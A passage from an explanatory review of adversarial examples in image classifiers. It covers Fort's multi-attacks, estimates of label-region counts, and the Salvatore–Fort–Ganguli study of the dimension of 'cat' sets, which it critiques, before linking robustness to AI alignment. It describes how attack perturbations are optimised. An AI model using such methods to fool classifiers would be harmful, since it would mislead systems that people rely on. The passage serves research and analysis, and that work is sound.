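Menn and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation of the relabelling experiment, in which a network might have learned from recognisable traces of the target. But their clearest evidence comes from untargeted attacks, which weaken the original object, while the relabelling experiment used targeted ones. Averaging also keeps only what the networks have in common, so it may remove most of what any single perturbation does. The results show that networks use some of the same features as people, but not that a typical perturbation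 consists mainly of those features.

### One perturbation for many labels

A single perturbation can also change the labels of many images at once. Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, looked for one δ that would give each image its own chosen label. The same δ might make a classifier label a picture of a cat "tree" and a picture of a house "dinosaur". The method averages the loss for the chosen label over all the images and adjusts δ to lower that average.

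On an ordinary ImageNet network, with images enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, the attack succeeded on every image in batches of up to about 160. It worked equally well on random noise. Averaging the outputs of several networks reduced the number of images one perturbation could handle. The perturbations were larger than the usual 8/255, so the result doesn't show that a very small change is enough.

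Fort used the result to estimate how many separate label regions surround an image. Suppose there are N of them, and that each has one of C labels at random. A perturbation that reaches some region around every image has a 1 in C chance of producing the chosen label on any one of them, and a chance of (1/C)ⁿ of doing so on all n. For at least one perturbation to succeed,

N × (1/C)ⁿ ≥ 1, so N ≥ Cⁿ

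With 1,000 labels and 100 images, N would be at least 10³⁰⁰. If so, a defence that finds and corrects wrong regions one at a time could never finish.

The estimate is much weaker than the experimental result, because one perturbation can give many images their target labels even if each image has few regions around it. Suppose there are two images and two labels, and a single straight boundary divides the surroundings of each image into two regions. If the two boundaries run in different directions, they cross, and each of the four combinations of labels has a perturbation that produces it. By the formula, each image would need four regions around it, but each has only two. In 150,528 dimensions, many more boundaries can cross in this way.

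Another of Fort's experiments gives better evidence for complicated regions. He found a flat slice of image space in which the points that the network labels "laptop" spell out the letters AGI. A network with simple, straight boundaries couldn't produce that shape.

### How much of image space a network calls a cat

The most ambitious recent explanation turns from the number of regions to their dimension. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) argue that the set of images a network confidently calls "cat" extends in so many directions that every other image is close to it. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for "cat":

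all x in [0, 1]ᴰ with p(cat | x) > 0.9

Here D is the number of pixel values and p is the network's softmax value for the label. The set includes every array of pixels that passes the threshold, even if it looks like static to a person.

The researchers sample images that the network classifies as "cat" with more than 90% confidence. They start with random noise, follow the gradient that raises the network's confidence in "cat", clip the pixel values to the allowed range, and stop as soon as the confidence passes 90%. They repeat this up to a million times and estimate the dimension of the resulting set of images in two ways.

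The participation ratio counts the directions in which the images vary substantially. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along perpendicular directions (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix), then

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Variances of 4, 4, 0 and 0 give 64/32 = 2, because the images vary equally in two directions. Variances of 4, 1, 1 and 0 also give 2, because the two weaker directions together count as much as the strong one.

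The other measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second neighbour is more than μ times as far away as the first with probability μ^(−d). In 20 dimensions, the second neighbour is more than 10% further away about 15% of the time, and in 500 dimensions this almost never happens. The method underestimates high dimensions unless the number of samples is enormous, so its results for networks are lower bounds.

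For comparison, the researchers measured the dimension of ordinary photographs of each class. The table includes CLIP, a network that matches images to written descriptions.

| Network | Pixel values | Participation ratio, photographs | Participation ratio, network | Neighbour method, photographs | Neighbour method, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 | about 20 | at least 500 |
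| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 10 | about 250 | about 24 | about 150 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 | about 45 | at least 3,450 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 | – | – |

The researchers call the gap between networks and people exponential misalignment because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. For CLIP, they defined the set by images' similarity to a text. The set for a string of random letters had about the same dimension as the set for "a photo of a bedroom", and samples from both looked like noise.

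A simple model connects dimension to distance. Suppose the network's set is an ellipsoid that extends in d of the D directions. The average squared distance from a random image to it is then roughly

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the directions in which the set doesn't extend, and it shrinks as d grows. In a simulation with 3,072 pixel values, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional sets to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. These correspond to L2 distances of about 22 and 7. Carlini and Wagner needed an average of only 0.33 to reach a random target label on CIFAR-10, so the model explains why the distance shrinks but not why it becomes so small.

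Salvatore and colleagues then tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks. As they expected, networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, and random images were further from those sets. The squared distance was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets and fell towards zero for the highest-dimensional ones. Starting from photographs instead of noise gave slightly shorter distances that followed the same trend. A group of ImageNet networks also followed this trend.

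For a few classes with the lowest dimensions, the samples began to look like members of the class. A network with 71% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer from sets with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. A network with 43% robust accuracy produced only noise, from sets with ratios between 1,397 and 3,016.

If this explanation is right, perturbation size measures a difference from human vision, because a large perturbation would be needed only if the range of images the network classifies as cats were nearly as narrow as the range a person would. But the evidence has three weaknesses.

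The comparison with people is uneven because the network's set contains every image the network accepts, while the human figure comes from photographs in a dataset. People would also accept a cat photograph with faint noise added in any direction, and a collection of such images could have far more than 20 dimensions when measured by the neighbour method. Nobody has sampled the full set of images that people would confidently call a cat.

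The sampling method may also produce some of the correlation between dimension and distance. An ordinary network reaches 90% confidence after a very small change to the starting noise, so its samples stay close to that noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions. For a robust network, the search has to change the noise much more and can lose more of that variety. A high measured dimension could then result from the short distance rather than cause it.

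The 90% confidence threshold is stricter for robust networks than for ordinary ones. Ordinary networks often give correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images at least 95% confidence, while robust networks give them 60% to 70%. The threshold therefore excludes many ordinary photographs from the robust networks' sets, which may make those sets look narrower. Training networks to have lower-dimensional sets, without adversarial training, would be a better test. None of the 18 networks was trained this way.

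The two groups also disagree about what to do. Salvatore and colleagues accept the evidence for fragile patterns but consider it a concession to let networks rely on them, because they think the aim should be to make machine vision work more like human vision. Ilyas and colleagues consider any pattern that predicts the label legitimate, and they think a network will ignore such a pattern only if its designers build human preferences into the training.

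### Image robustness as a small model of alignment

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act on human values and intentions. Salvatore and colleagues describe adversarial examples as "a prototypical warmup problem of misalignment at the level of perception". In both alignment and image classification, people can't write down the judgement they want a machine to copy, so developers train it on examples. Its outputs then match human judgement on almost all ordinary inputs, but a deliberate search quickly finds inputs where they don't. Tests on typical cases can't rule out these failures, which can be too rare to meet by chance and still lie close to every input. The researchers warn that if a decade of work hasn't solved this problem for ten kinds of object, getting good behaviour across all possible images and texts may be even harder.

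*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay, is more hopeful. It describes a 2018 exchange between two alignment researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in what a network learns, and he thought no realistic amount of computing power would remove them. Christiano guessed that classifying every perturbed image correctly takes a larger network and more data, but that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

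The essay leans towards Christiano's view, largely because of an experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo. They trained networks to resist L2 perturbations of up to 10 and then attacked them with perturbations of up to 30. The attacks that changed the networks' labels also changed the answers of people who saw the images for up to 0.8 seconds, while random perturbations of size 30 had no effect on people. So the networks had become sensitive to some of the same changes as people. A perturbation of 30 is large, though, equivalent to moving every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by about 20/255. The experiment doesn't show how these networks differ from people at smaller sizes.

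Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling results on CIFAR-10 give Christiano's guess some support, but the computation they estimate for human-level performance is far beyond what is feasible.

A commenter on the essay doubts that success with images would carry over to alignment at all. Adversarial training needs a list of permitted attacks and a correct label for every attacked input. With images, a limit on perturbation size supplies both, because researchers can assume that a slightly altered image of a cat still shows a cat. An AI system that searches for good outcomes could propose situations unlike any that people have judged, and no known measure of distance guarantees that nearby situations are equally good. Developers could ask people to judge each new situation, but that would be slow and expensive, and human judgement may have its own adversarial examples.
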